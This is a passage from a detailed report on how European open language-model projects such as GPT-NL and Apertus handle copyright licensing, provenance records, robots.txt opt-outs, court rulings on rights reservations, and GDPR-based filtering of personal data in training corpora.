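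The strictest version of the policy comes from the Netherlands, where the research organisation TNO, the academic IT cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute are building a model called GPT-NL. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) starts from the position that training requires the copyright holder's permission. The courts have not settled whether a model is a derivative work, meaning a transformed version of the texts it learned from. Because models can memorise parts of those texts, van Oort and colleagues assume that it might be. They therefore exclude works under licences that forbid derivatives. They also exclude share-alike works, because the model might have to carry the same licence, and works limited to non-commercial use, because the model is meant for business too. They accept public-domain text and text under two Creative Commons licences,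 CC0, which waives all rights, and CC BY, which requires only credit. For code, they accept four common licences.

They also rejected Common Crawl as a whole because they know of no crawling tool that detects every machine-readable form of opt-out with an acceptable error rate.

GPT-NL left out all of Wikipedia because of the share-alike rule. The team instead used Wikidata, a database of facts under CC0, and wrote scripts that turn each entry into a Dutch sentence, for example that Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange. A language model then rephrased the sentences to make them less repetitive. This produced 1.3 billion tokens, but the text still reads less well than human writing. *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), from the digital policy think tank Open Future, argues that leaving out Wikipedia was unnecessary because the share-alike condition almost certainly does not apply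 to a model's weights. If that is right, GPT-NL gave up one of the best Dutch sources to avoid a risk that does not exist. Its team could reply that it had to decide before any court had ruled.

Openly licensed data can still raise copyright questions. CC BY requires crediting the author, which a published dataset can do but a model's answers normally do not. It is also hard to establish that copyright has expired. The GPT-NL team worked with Dutch archives and took only works at least 100 years old, but EU copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. A pamphlet written in 1925 by someone who died in 1960 is protected until the end of 2030.

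### Negotiated licences

Open sources contain little recent journalism, so GPT-NL also made agreements with rightholders. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) announced that members of the publishers' association NDP Nieuwsmedia would provide archives from over 30 national and regional news titles, and that the news agency ANP would join them. TNO expected this to double the amount of high-quality Dutch data. In the end the news publishers and other partners supplied about 25 billion Dutch tokens, on top of 36 billion in the public corpus.

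Open Future reports that the publishers received nothing in advance and will instead share half of the model's net licence revenue. This made the deal affordable for a project with a public budget of €13.5 million, but the publishers will be paid only if the model earns net licence revenue. The think tank objects that such deals benefit only rightholders who are organised enough to negotiate. It is unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will get anything. Open Future proposes replacing the opt-out with a levy on all commercial use of models trained on public information, which would also raise money from developers who would never sign a contract.

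When a publisher ends its licence, it is hard to remove its texts from a model already trained on them. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that the GPT-NL team considers retraining on demand technically infeasible. A publisher that withdraws continues to receive compensation until a new version replaces the old one. TNO's *GPT‑NL* explains that TNO keeps the weights under a controlled licence so that it knows who uses the model and can tell them about changes after an opt-out. The team publishes only a description of the licensed texts, so outsiders cannot examine them. With these restrictions, GPT-NL cannot be fully open in the way that Apertus is.

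### How much text each policy yields

| Project | Where the text comes from | Size | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Web datasets, minus sites that opted out | 15 trillion tokens | 1,811 |
| EngGPT2 | Web datasets, minus text with signs of commercial publication; some synthetic text | 2.5 trillion tokens | Mainly English and Italian, with four other European languages |
| TildeOpen | Web and open datasets, relying on their compilers | 2 trillion tokens | 34 |
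| Common Corpus | Public-domain and openly licensed text only | About 2 trillion tokens | At least 50 |
| GPT-NL | Public-domain and permissively licensed text, plus negotiated licences | About 0.55 trillion tokens | Dutch, English, German, Danish, Frisian |

These totals are only roughly comparable because each project divides text into tokens in its own way, and some count the same page more than once. TildeOpen had 1.88 trillion tokens before it repeated text in small languages up to 2.5 times. The English datasets behind Apertus overlap, so its 15 trillion tokens also include repeats.

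The datasets are easier to compare in a single language, such as Dutch. Common Corpus contains around 8 billion Dutch tokens, mostly from library material about 140 years old. GPT-NL worked with Dutch institutions to raise that to 36 billion in its public corpus, including 14 billion from municipal council papers. Licensed news brings the total to about 61 billion. TildeOpen, which also covers 33 other languages, took 42 billion Dutch tokens from existing datasets without negotiating with anyone. Open Future cites a single web dataset, HPLT v3.0, with more than 150 billion Dutch tokens.

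Training text differs in age as well as quantity. About three quarters of GPT-NL's English tokens come from public-domain books and historical newspapers. Van Oort and colleagues accept this because they intend the model to interpret documents that a user or database supplies, rather than recall facts about the world. Open Future links the data policy to the model's weak benchmark results, but concedes that its comparison with Apertus is not a controlled experiment.

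### What a provenance record holds

Whatever the policy, the team needs a provenance record for each document. Suppose that Common Crawl copied an article on pruning apple trees from an invented Swiss magazine, *Gartenblatt*, and that the article reached a training corpus through FineWeb-2. Its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The article's full address on the magazine's site | A robots.txt file may close only some folders, so the domain name is not enough |
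| Crawl date | 14 March 2019 | Shows which version of the page the team has |
| Licence | None stated; the author keeps the copyright | Shows that the copy rests on Article 4 and not on permission |
| Opt-out status and date | Open to all listed crawlers on 15 January 2025; robots.txt file saved | Proves what the team knew when it decided |
| Filters applied | Opt-out filter 2.0, passed; personal data filter 1.3, one email address replaced | Allows a search for everything a faulty filter handled |
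| Dataset version | FineWeb-2, version 2.0.1 | Lets someone else find the same text |

In May 2026 the magazine closes its site to AI crawlers and asks whether the model was trained on its work. The team searches the source addresses and finds 412 articles. It can tell the magazine that all of them were open to crawlers on the date it checked, show the saved file, and mark the articles for exclusion from the next corpus. A month later an engineer discovers that version 1.3 of the personal data filter missed addresses with unusual endings. The team finds the documents that went through that version and filters only those again.

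The record of each document's source needs to stay linked to its text. Training software converts documents to tokens and joins them into long sequences. If a document's identifier is lost at that point, nobody can tell which stage of training used the document.

Storing a record of where each document came from is affordable. FineWeb-2 has about 5 billion documents in 8 terabytes of compressed text, and a 300-character record for each would add about 1.5 terabytes before compression.

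Parts of such a system already exist. Each document in Common Corpus has an identifier, the name of its collection and its type of open content. Code in StarCoderData, which Apertus and EngGPT2 both use, can be traced to its source. The dataset's compilers processed removal requests up to 9 February 2023 and built a tool that lets programmers check whether generated code matches the training data. The Apertus report gives version numbers for FineWeb-2 and FineWeb-Edu but only names for several other datasets, and a name alone is weak evidence of what the model was trained on if the compiler later changes the contents.

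Good records also let a team build more than one corpus. Article 3 of the copyright directive has a separate exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine text for scientific research, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. A university could train one model for research on everything it may lawfully read, and a second for general release on a narrower selection. It would use the licence and opt-out fields to choose the documents for each corpus.

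### How provenance fails

The compilers of a dataset can license only the rights they hold, which for web text are usually rights in the collection and not in the texts themselves. Ciarfaglia and colleagues list FineWeb-2 under the Open Data Commons Attribution licence, which permits commercial use. But the person who wrote the apple tree article never gave Hugging Face, the company that compiled FineWeb-2, any right to license the article. A record therefore needs separate entries for the dataset's licence and the work's licence. A team that copies the first into the second will report billions of pages as openly licensed when the people who wrote them never agreed to that.

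Licence notices on the pages themselves can also mislead. Van Oort and colleagues helped to create a tool that searches Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices and records where on the page each one appears. It found 2.8 million Dutch documents, with about 2.8 billion tokens. Some of the notices did not cover the page's text, such as a footer line saying that the site's icons are under CC BY. To keep such errors out of GPT-NL, the team kept only sites whose licences were all acceptable and appeared in the header or footer, and then checked by hand every site with more than 250,000 words. About 37 million words remained, less than 2% of the original. The team also discarded share-alike pages and small sites that it had no time to check, so the loss is not an error rate.

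Copying makes the problem worse. Suppose a gardening enthusiast reposts the apple tree article on a site with that kind of footer. A search tool may label the copy CC BY. When the team removes duplicates, it may keep the enthusiast's version and delete the magazine's, along with its address. If *Gartenblatt* then opts out, the filter won't find the magazine's address and will leave the article in. To prevent this, the team can store the addresses of all deleted duplicates with the surviving copy and remove the text if any of those sites has opted out. The drawback is that one site's opt-out could then remove a press release that fifty others publish freely.

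Repackaging also hides where data came from. FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, which is a selection from Common Crawl, which copied the original websites. Each compiler may drop a field that the next one needs. Text generated by other models makes origins still harder to trace. EngGPT2's training mix includes instruction data from Nvidia, which Nvidia produced largely with models from the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek. This data makes up about 14% of the total, based on the percentages that Ciarfaglia and colleagues give for each training stage. They warn that anyone who distributes a model trained on it becomes subject to conditions in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, which is awkward because EngGPT2's makers call it sovereign. GPT-NL accepts model-generated text only if it is a translation or conversion of a source that the project can trace.

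Audits suggest that dataset documentation is usually incomplete. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) summarises several audits that examined Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues found that more than 70% of the datasets they audited there and on GitHub omitted a licence. Stalnaker and colleagues found that 27.6% of Hugging Face datasets declared a licence in machine-readable form. Kapitsaki read the description pages of 11,682 popular datasets and found that only 3.47% described the source data.

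A dataset without a licence is not necessarily unlawful, and many of the uploads are experiments that nobody else uses. Another audit found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of those with no downloads. Kapitsaki's figure is harder to dismiss because it concerns popular datasets. A missing source is a bigger problem than a missing licence, because a team that knows the source can usually look up the terms but cannot check a licence without knowing the source.

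The Apertus team checked the licences of its post-training datasets by hand. For each mixture, it compared the overall licence with the licences of all the parts, and dropped the few mixtures whose compilers had relicensed material without the right to do so. That is feasible for a list of datasets that people can read in a few weeks. For billions of web pages, a team needs a machine-readable statement of each owner's wishes, and usually the only one available is the site's robots.txt file.

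## Removing work whose owners have opted out

Each group of rules in a robots.txt file starts with the name of a crawler and lists the parts of the site that this crawler may not fetch. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but keep its articles out of OpenAI's models might publish this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler, and the single slash means the whole site. The asterisk covers every crawler without its own group, so search engines may fetch everything except the subscribers' pages.

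### The signals an owner can use

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) note in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that it has no way to express preferences about AI. Owners can only block crawlers by name, so they have to know about GPTBot, ByteDance's Bytespider, Common Crawl's CCBot and many others.

Newer signals name the use instead of the crawler. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, launched Content Signals in 2025, which let an owner refuse training by writing "Content-Signal: ai-train=no" in robots.txt. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) puts the opt-out in a separate file, in the header that a server sends with each page, or in a tag inside the page. French publishers developed it through a W3C community group, but it is not a W3C standard. Some owners write in their terms of service, in a sentence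 meant for human readers, that nobody may use the site for AI training.

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour a common signal for opting out of AI training (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*), but none of them honours it yet. To use the signal, an owner adds a group to the site's robots.txt file under the invented crawler name "__usage_ai-training" and lists the parts of the site that are closed to training. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the draft specification for the signal to the IETF, which sets internet standards, and Anthropic has also pledged support, according to *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026). Under the draft, a group addressed to all crawlers does not count as a training preference, so an owner who already blocks every crawler still has to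 add the new group.

The companies interpret the signal slightly differently. Google will also apply it to grounding, in which the Gemini chatbot looks up web pages to answer a question, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft will stop treating its older NoArchive and NoCache tags as opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that relied on them will lose their protection there unless they switch. A training team therefore has to keep updating the opt-outs it checks for. A filter that searches only for the names of known crawlers would miss both Content Signals and the new group.

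### Which signals count in law

Article 4 of the copyright directive requires a reservation to be made in an appropriate manner, and national parliaments have implemented this differently. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compares five national laws. In Germany, a reservation for online works takes effect only if it is machine-readable. Poland also requires metadata, the Czech and Hungarian laws specify machine-readable means, and the Slovak law prescribes no form. A sentence in a site's terms of service could therefore satisfy the Slovak law but not the German one, although courts have to interpret both in line with the directive.

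German courts have been dealing with a reservation of rights written in ordinary language since the stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that had built a freely available dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. An agency that distributed his pictures had made the reservation. In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg remarked, though its decision did not depend on the point, that a reservation in natural language may be machine-readable. The legal scholar João Quintais called this view "contrary to Recital 18" of the directive.

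On appeal, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg described the question as disputed in December 2025. It considered the requirement open to any technology and listed robots.txt and TDMRep among the forms under discussion. It also treated the agency's reservation as the photographer's, because the agency acted as a licensee under a contract. Kneschke lost in both Hamburg courts and appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026 (dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) previewed the hearing). Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the ruling.

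In October 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled, in a case about a news monitoring service, that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not a sufficient opt-out. In December 2024 the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. It also treated large-scale scraping and indexing as text and data mining. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), if the EU's Court of Justice agrees, Article 4 will govern almost all automated reading of the open web as well as AI training.

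The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on any of this. In *Like Company*, Advocate General Szpunar advised it not to answer the questions on training. One reason was the lack of evidence that Google had used the publisher's articles. A press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives a second reason, that training is not an "online use" of press publications. Szpunar still discussed the hypothetical questions but warned that some of his views are provisional.

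*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar's opinion accepts robots.txt as a common way to reserve rights, along with Google-Extended, the name under which Google lets sites refuse AI uses in that file. Even a reservation in the terms of service could suffice if current crawlers can reliably understand it. The judges have begun to deliberate but have set no date for the judgment.

If courts adopt this test, whether a written opt-out is legally effective will depend on what software can understand at the time. Developers of language models would then find it hard to claim that no program can understand "you may not use our articles to train AI". The directive stops contracts from overriding several of its exceptions, but not the one in Article 4. A site's terms of service might therefore also forbid mining by contract, at least for those who accepted them, even where the terms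 fail as a reservation of rights.

The European Commission has tried to reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on a list of recognised protocols. Companies that sign the Code of Practice already promise to follow robots.txt, protocols that standards organisations adopt, and other widely used protocols that stakeholders agree on at EU level. *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on a blog that argues the technology industry's side, reports that stakeholders disagreed at a first workshop in June 2026 and that the Commission then postponed the second. The Commission had looked at seven solutions, especially TDMRep and a protocol from the Creator Assertions Working Group. It had not published a list by October 2026.

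The article objects that signals attached to individual files are easy to alter, that websites routinely strip them out, and that they cannot reliably show who owns a work. The law firm Garrigues explains that creators still want them because a robots.txt file requires a website the owner controls, and an illustrator whose pictures circulate through marketplaces, email and file-sharing links has none. Both points seem right, which may explain why the parties could not agree in one workshop. Until a list exists, robots.txt is the only signal that signatories have expressly promised to read, but the Code does not affect rights reservations made by other appropriate means.

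### How Apertus's filter works

The Apertus team had only robots.txt to work with at scale, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied it to every pretraining dataset in the following steps:

1. They ranked web domains by the amount of text each contributes to FineWeb, for English, and FineWeb-2, for other languages, and took the top million from each ranking.
2. They fetched the robots.txt file of every listed site that was still reachable in January 2025. Some domains were on both lists and some sites had gone offline, so they obtained fewer than two million files.
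3. They looked in each file for rules addressed to a fixed list of AI crawlers.
4. They removed whatever those rules blocked from all the crawls between 2013 and 2024.
5. Where they found no file, they kept the text.

The filter removed an estimated 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. The second figure may be lower because fewer owners opt out outside the English-speaking web. Coverage may also have been thinner there, since a million domains had to represent more than 1,800 languages.

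Step 4 distinguishes this filter from common practice, which follows the robots.txt file as it stood on the day of the crawl. This matters because most of the objections came late. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the 20 domains that lose the most documents under the retroactive filter, mainly news, science and health sites. One of them blocked Bytespider as early as 2021, but OpenAI's crawler began to appear in their robots.txt files only in mid-2023, and those of other large companies by mid-2024. By then Common Crawl had more than a decade of their pages.

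In an invented example, Common Crawl copied a report on a flood from an Austrian newspaper, *Talpost*, in June 2019, when the newspaper's robots.txt file had no rules about AI. In March 2024 the newspaper closed its whole site to AI crawlers, and in April it published an article about a new bridge.

| Situation | Filtering at crawl time | Retroactive filtering, as in Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| *Talpost* blocks GPTBot and CCBot in March 2024 | The flood report stays; the bridge article was never collected | Both are absent |
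| It blocks GPTBot only | Both stay, because CCBot may still fetch them | Both are absent |
| It blocks both crawlers, but its server is down in January 2025 | The flood report stays | The flood report stays, because a missing file counts as permission |
| It blocks both crawlers, but it ranks below the top million | The flood report stays | The flood report stays, because nobody checks the file |
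| It waits until March 2025 to block them | Both stay | Both stay, because the team read the file too early |

Common Crawl, the main source of training text, still collects pages from many sites that have objected to AI training. Among sites that block AI crawlers by name in the five countries Lawenda studied, only 18% (Hungary) to 53% (Poland) also block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot.

The law may or may not require retroactive filtering. One argument against it is that the 2019 copy was lawful when Common Crawl made it, and Article 4 allows miners to keep copies for as long as the mining requires. But a team that downloads the dataset in 2025 makes new copies after the owner has objected, and Article 4 does not specify when the reservation must exist. Filtering retroactively is legally safer, but it removes between 4% and 8% of the text.

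The Apertus team also interpreted the files in the owners' favour. It ran no crawler of its own, so no site could have blocked it by name, and it treated a block on other companies' crawlers as a refusal of AI training in general. The Amsterdam court required more of owners than such a block. Lawenda found that between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) of the sites with crawler blocks name only one operator's crawlers. A narrow reader could say that these owners have reserved their rights against that operator alone.

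### EngGPT2's different safeguard

EngGPT2's risk score is based on signs of commercial publication and does not use robots.txt, so *Talpost*'s opt-out would not affect it. Unlike the Apertus filter, which checks only the address, the score might catch a copy of the flood report on another site if the copy included the copyright notice.

The Apertus filter is closer than EngGPT2's method to the legal duty to identify and respect reservations. The Apertus team can show an owner the file on which it based its decision, while EngGPT2's makers can show only a score.

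The AI Act duty may not apply to EngGPT2. Ciarfaglia and colleagues classify it as a general-purpose model and advertise its "full alignment to the EU AI Act", but they put its training compute at 5.7 × 10^22 operations, below the Commission's rule of thumb of 10^23. Copyright law has no such threshold, so a reservation under Article 4 binds the makers of models of any size.

### Copies on other sites

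Filtering by web address removes a publisher's own pages but leaves every copy on other sites. Fan and colleagues measured this on FineWeb-Edu, one of the English datasets used to train Apertus. Before and after filtering, they searched for documents that shared 50 consecutive tokens with a document from a given website.

| Website whose text they searched for | Matching documents before filtering | After filtering |
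|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The New York Times figure fell by a quarter. Since the filtered corpus was also 8% smaller, the number of matching documents must have fallen by roughly 30%. In a corpus of a billion documents, a share of 0.267% would still be 2.67 million documents.

Not all of these matches are copies of the newspaper's work. Fan and colleagues inspected the matches by hand and found that many of the remaining New York Times overlaps came from republished articles. Medical Xpress republishes material from other sources, so a matching page may be the original. Most of the Stack Exchange matches were references to other websites. A run of 50 tokens can also be a lawful quotation, or a passage from a news agency that several papers printed. The figures are an upper limit on the copied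 text that the search could find, and do not cover paraphrases or translations.

A team could also use the same search to remove any document that shares a long passage with a blocked site. This filter would remove documents that quote the site or reprint the same press release, as well as copies of its articles. To recognise the reserved articles, the team would have to copy and analyse them, which is arguably the use that their owners refused. The opinion in *Like Company* does not obviously require such a filter. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar would bar developers from using openly illegal sources such as pirate libraries, and a gardening blog with one copied article would hardly count as one.

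### Sites that nobody checked

Two million domains are a small part of the web, since Germany alone has more than 18 million registered domains. The ranking by volume makes the gap less serious, because large sites opt out far more often than small ones. Longpre and colleagues, whose audit Lawenda cites, found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that contribute the most tokens to three training corpora, and on 3.4% of a random sample of the domains in those corpora. Lawenda found a similar pattern in each country, where sites on a list of popular domains opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the others.

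The amount of opted-out text left in the corpus can still be large. Suppose the unchecked sites hold a fifth of the text and owners have reserved 3% of that fifth. Then 0.6% of the corpus is opted-out text that the filter never examined, or 90 billion tokens in a corpus of 15 trillion. The Apertus report does not give the amount of text outside the list. A team can calculate this from its provenance records, and it should publish the result next to the percentage removed.

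Treating a missing robots.txt file as permission fits the logic of Article 4, but a failed request for the file doesn't show that it is missing. Some sites block automated visitors at the network level, through a service such as Cloudflare, and Lawenda notes that such blocking leaves no trace in the files a researcher collects. These sites may also refuse the request for robots.txt, and the filter would then treat a highly restrictive site as open. The team could record whether the server reported that no file exists, refused access or failed to respond. For sites that have gone offline, the team could consult old robots.txt files in the Internet Archive, which Fan and colleagues used for their timeline.

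### Who sets the signal

Everything so far assumes that a robots.txt file expresses the wishes of the person who owns the text. Lawenda, a researcher at the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center, tested this assumption in October 2026. The study covers every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists derived from Common Crawl, or 3,445,751 reachable sites. Lawenda collected each site's robots.txt, TDMRep file, page headers and similar signals, then compared each file with the templates of known platforms and with all the other files to find out who had written it.

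Of these sites, 45,837 opt out, and the share ranges from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, more than 93% of opt-outs use crawler blocks or Content Signals. TDMRep accounts for at most 1.73% of opt-outs, and fewer than 0.1% of sites opt out in their terms of service. The dispute in the German courts over natural-language opt-outs therefore affects few websites, though those few may include publishers with a great deal of text.

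Vendor defaults, the settings a platform or hosting company applies unless the customer changes them, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, compared with 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak default opt-outs come from the e-commerce platform Shoptet, whose standard robots.txt allows search but refuses AI training. Archived copies of 25 shops show that the refusal appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%.

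Customers rarely use settings that they have to switch on. Cloudflare offers a managed robots.txt that blocks AI crawlers, and between 0.32% and 2.09% of the sites it serves use it. Squarespace, a website builder, has a similar setting, which 0.19% of its live sites use. By contrast, the platform IdoSell turns the block on by default, and 95% of its Polish shops have it. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users.

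It is legally unclear whether a platform's default opt-out counts as the shop owner's own. Article 4 refers to a reservation by rightholders, and the Hamburg appeal court could attribute the agency's reservation to Kneschke because a licence connected them. A shop owner who rents software from Shoptet has granted no comparable licence, and may not own the text if the product descriptions came from the manufacturer. If filtering is retroactive, a default that a platform introduced in August 2026 would remove everything its shops had published since 2013, without any shop owner having decided to opt out. Honouring the defaults is still the sensible choice for most teams, because they would otherwise have to guess which of several thousand identical files reflect a real decision, and the text of online shops is seldom worth the risk of guessing wrong.

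Lawenda also found that the lists leave out some of the sites that opt out. Slovakia's registry publishes all of its domains, so Lawenda could crawl a random sample of 10,000 for comparison. In the sample, 4.30% of reachable sites opt out, against 2.94% on the list derived from Common Crawl, so the list misses about a third of the opt-outs. Most of the missing sites block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl respects the block, so these sites rarely enter its index or any list made from it.

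This gap does less harm to a training corpus than to research. A site that has always blocked CCBot contributes no text to Common Crawl, so there is nothing to filter. The risk lies with sites that Common Crawl visited before they blocked it. The Apertus team reduced that risk by ranking domains using text accumulated over many years instead of recent crawls. However, figures based on Common Crawl understate how many owners object to AI training.

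The classification of signals seems reliable. Blind labels from a language model, not a person, agreed with it on 299 of 300 test sites. Attribution to a particular author is less reliable. Lawenda classed 42% to 58% of the opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany as individual files written for one site, but 43% of the individual files looked machine-generated on closer examination, so the share written by owners is lower. The study covers five neighbouring countries, and only the Slovak sample was random.

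### Opt-out, consent and the case for opt-in

Hutiri and colleagues argue that an opt-out rule amounts to opt-in by default, since a work is available to every developer until its owner learns how to object. Copyright normally requires permission before copying. They also consider the burden unreasonable, because an owner cannot find every copy of a work on the web, as the figures from Fan and colleagues illustrate, or send a separate objection to every AI system. Objecting after training has no effect on the finished model. If a developer then uses that model to generate training text for a successor, nobody can trace the original owner.

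Developers also decide for themselves whether to obey opt-outs. Hutiri and colleagues cite measurements in which many bots rarely checked robots.txt and obeyed it less often as its rules became stricter. The researchers work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns large music and film catalogues and would gain from a rule requiring permission, but that does not make their argument wrong.

A proposed opt-in system would make refusal the default and ask owners for conditional consent, which software would check when a user requests an output. For example, a songwriter could allow educational uses of a song but refuse advertising. This requires a company to control access to the model, so it would do little for an open model like Apertus, which anyone can run on their own machine without the check.

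Lawenda's figures support one part of the case for opt-in. If no more than about 2% of owners use the opt-out setting their platform offers, the silence of the rest is poor evidence that they agree, but it is also poor evidence that they object. Some have probably never heard of the setting, and others may want AI assistants to find their sites.

The feasibility argument against opt-in also starts from owners' inertia. In *The Battle for Data* (2026), which Meta funded, the economist Biga points out that developers would need a licence for every piece of content under opt-in. If most owners never answer, the corpus shrinks to the works of the few who do, whatever the rest would have wanted. Biga adds that countries with restrictive rules give up the chance to build models that understand their own language and culture, and that copyright still protects creators against infringing outputs.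 Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer organisation, reaches a similar conclusion in its response to a 2026 call for evidence on copyright. It argues that mining is used to find patterns, not to copy works for people to enjoy, and urges the Commission not to narrow the exception for AI training.

GPT-NL is the best available test of whether opt-in is feasible. Its permission-based corpus came to about 0.55 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Apertus. Opt-in is therefore possible for a language with public archives and an organised press. Most of the 1,811 languages in the Apertus data have no publishers' association to contact, so an opt-in rule would in practice exclude them. More owners might take part if they were paid, but no one has tried that across the open web.

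Biga concedes that opt-out is fair only if owners can tell when a reservation is valid, which in practice requires standard machine-readable signals. The European Union does not yet have these signals. Opt-in would need them too, as well as a rule on who may give consent. A platform that now writes "ai-train=no" for thousands of shops could instead put a licence for AI training into its terms of service. Shop owners who never change a setting would then have opted in.

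## Removing personal data and harmful text

A website's owner can close it to AI crawlers, but the people described on its pages usually cannot. For example, someone who once asked for advice on a health forum cannot edit the forum's robots.txt file. Data protection law gives these people their own rights, which apply whether or not the text is copyrighted.

### What the law asks of a training corpus

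The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains that a developer who trains on a dataset that someone else scraped is in principle responsible for its own use of the data, while the scraper is responsible for the scraping. A team that downloads FineWeb-2 therefore still needs its own legal basis.

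The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) describes a three-step test for relying on legitimate interests, the usual legal basis. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, as building a chatbot would be. Second, the developer must need the personal data to pursue that interest and have no less intrusive way to do so. Third, the interest must be weighed against the rights of the people in the data, which depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect, including whether they know that the data are online.

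The controller must also practise data minimisation by collecting only the personal data that the purpose requires. The EDPB suggests that, before scraping, a developer can set precise criteria and exclude websites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data or that clearly oppose scraping. An opt-out filter like the one behind Apertus therefore serves data protection as well as copyright. After scraping, the developer can apply "syntax-based" filters, which find data by their written form. The board adopted these guidelines for public consultation in July 2026. They cover only private organisations, so they do not directly address ETH Zurich and EPFL.

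The GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include health, religion and political opinions, unless a specific exception applies. A web corpus is bound to contain such data. The EDPB thinks that *GC and Others*, a Court of Justice ruling on search engines, may be relevant when a developer collects sensitive data incidentally, provided that the developer takes measures against collecting and spreading it. A developer who made no attempt to keep health data out could hardly rely on that ruling.

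The rights of access and erasure apply to the finished model unless it is anonymous. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining personal data through queries, is insignificant. Authorities judge this from the developer's documentation, so a developer who claims anonymity needs evidence of how well its filters worked.

### The assessment under Swiss law

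Rosenthal and Veraldi (2025), the two lawyers who advised the Apertus project, reach a more permissive conclusion for Switzerland in *Das Training von KI-Sprachmodellen mit fremden Inhalten und Daten aus rechtlicher Sicht*. They consider training on public texts generally lawful without consent, if the developer avoids illegal sources and sites that have objected through recognised standards.

They argue that a model that reads a private person's birthday once does not normally retain it and learns only a little about how sentences on birthdays work. An invented sentence stating that Peter Muster was born on 1 January 1980 would teach it the same thing. Developers therefore do not need true details about private people and should remove them as far as reasonable automatic cleaning allows. Checking every document individually would make training impossible, so in their view the law cannot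 demand it. The details a model does retain appear in many sources and mostly concern public figures, about whom the public has an interest in being informed.

The weak point is the inference that frequently repeated information is of public interest. If harassers post a woman's address on hundreds of pages, a model may learn it for the same reason it learns a president's birthday. Removing duplicate pages, which Rosenthal and Veraldi mention as a standard protection, helps only if the copies are nearly identical.

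The assessment also assumes that the source material stays private, but anyone can rebuild the Apertus corpus. Most of that text was already public, so the additional exposure is probably small. Another fully open project should still check this assumption before relying on the assessment's conclusion.

ETH Zurich is a federal body, so it needs a basis in statute to process personal data and cannot use the justifications open to private developers. Rosenthal and Veraldi find that basis in the ETH Act, which lets the university process the personal data that a research project requires, including sensitive data. They count training a language model as research even if the university then publishes the model. A company in the EU that deploys Apertus may still face scrutiny. If a model retains personal data, the EDPB expects authorities to ask whether the company deploying it properly checked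 that the developer had not processed the data unlawfully.

### What the Apertus patterns catch

Apertus's personal data filter is syntax-based. Hernández-Cano and colleagues searched the corpus with regular expressions, which are formulas that describe the shape of a piece of text, for email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and IBANs (international bank account numbers). They replaced each match with a marker. A simple pattern for email addresses looks like this:

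```
[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}
```

It matches a run of letters, digits and certain signs, then an @, then a domain name that ends in a dot and at least two letters. Suppose that a mother wrote this invented post on a public forum:

> I'm Marlies Tobler, Lindenweg 14, Thun. My son Jonas is nine and has had epilepsy since March. Can anyone recommend a neurologist? Write to m.tobler@example.ch or m.tobler (at) example.ch, or ring 033 000 12 34. Donations for our parents' group: CH93 0076 2011 6238 5295 7.

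| Detail | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| m.tobler@example.ch | Replaced | It has the shape of an email address |
| m.tobler (at) example.ch | Stays | It has no @ sign |
| Bank account number | Replaced, if the pattern allows spaces | IBANs have a fixed form |
| Phone number | Stays | The filter has no pattern for phone numbers |
| Names and street address | Stay | They have no fixed form |
| Jonas's epilepsy | Stays | Only the meaning of the sentence reveals it |

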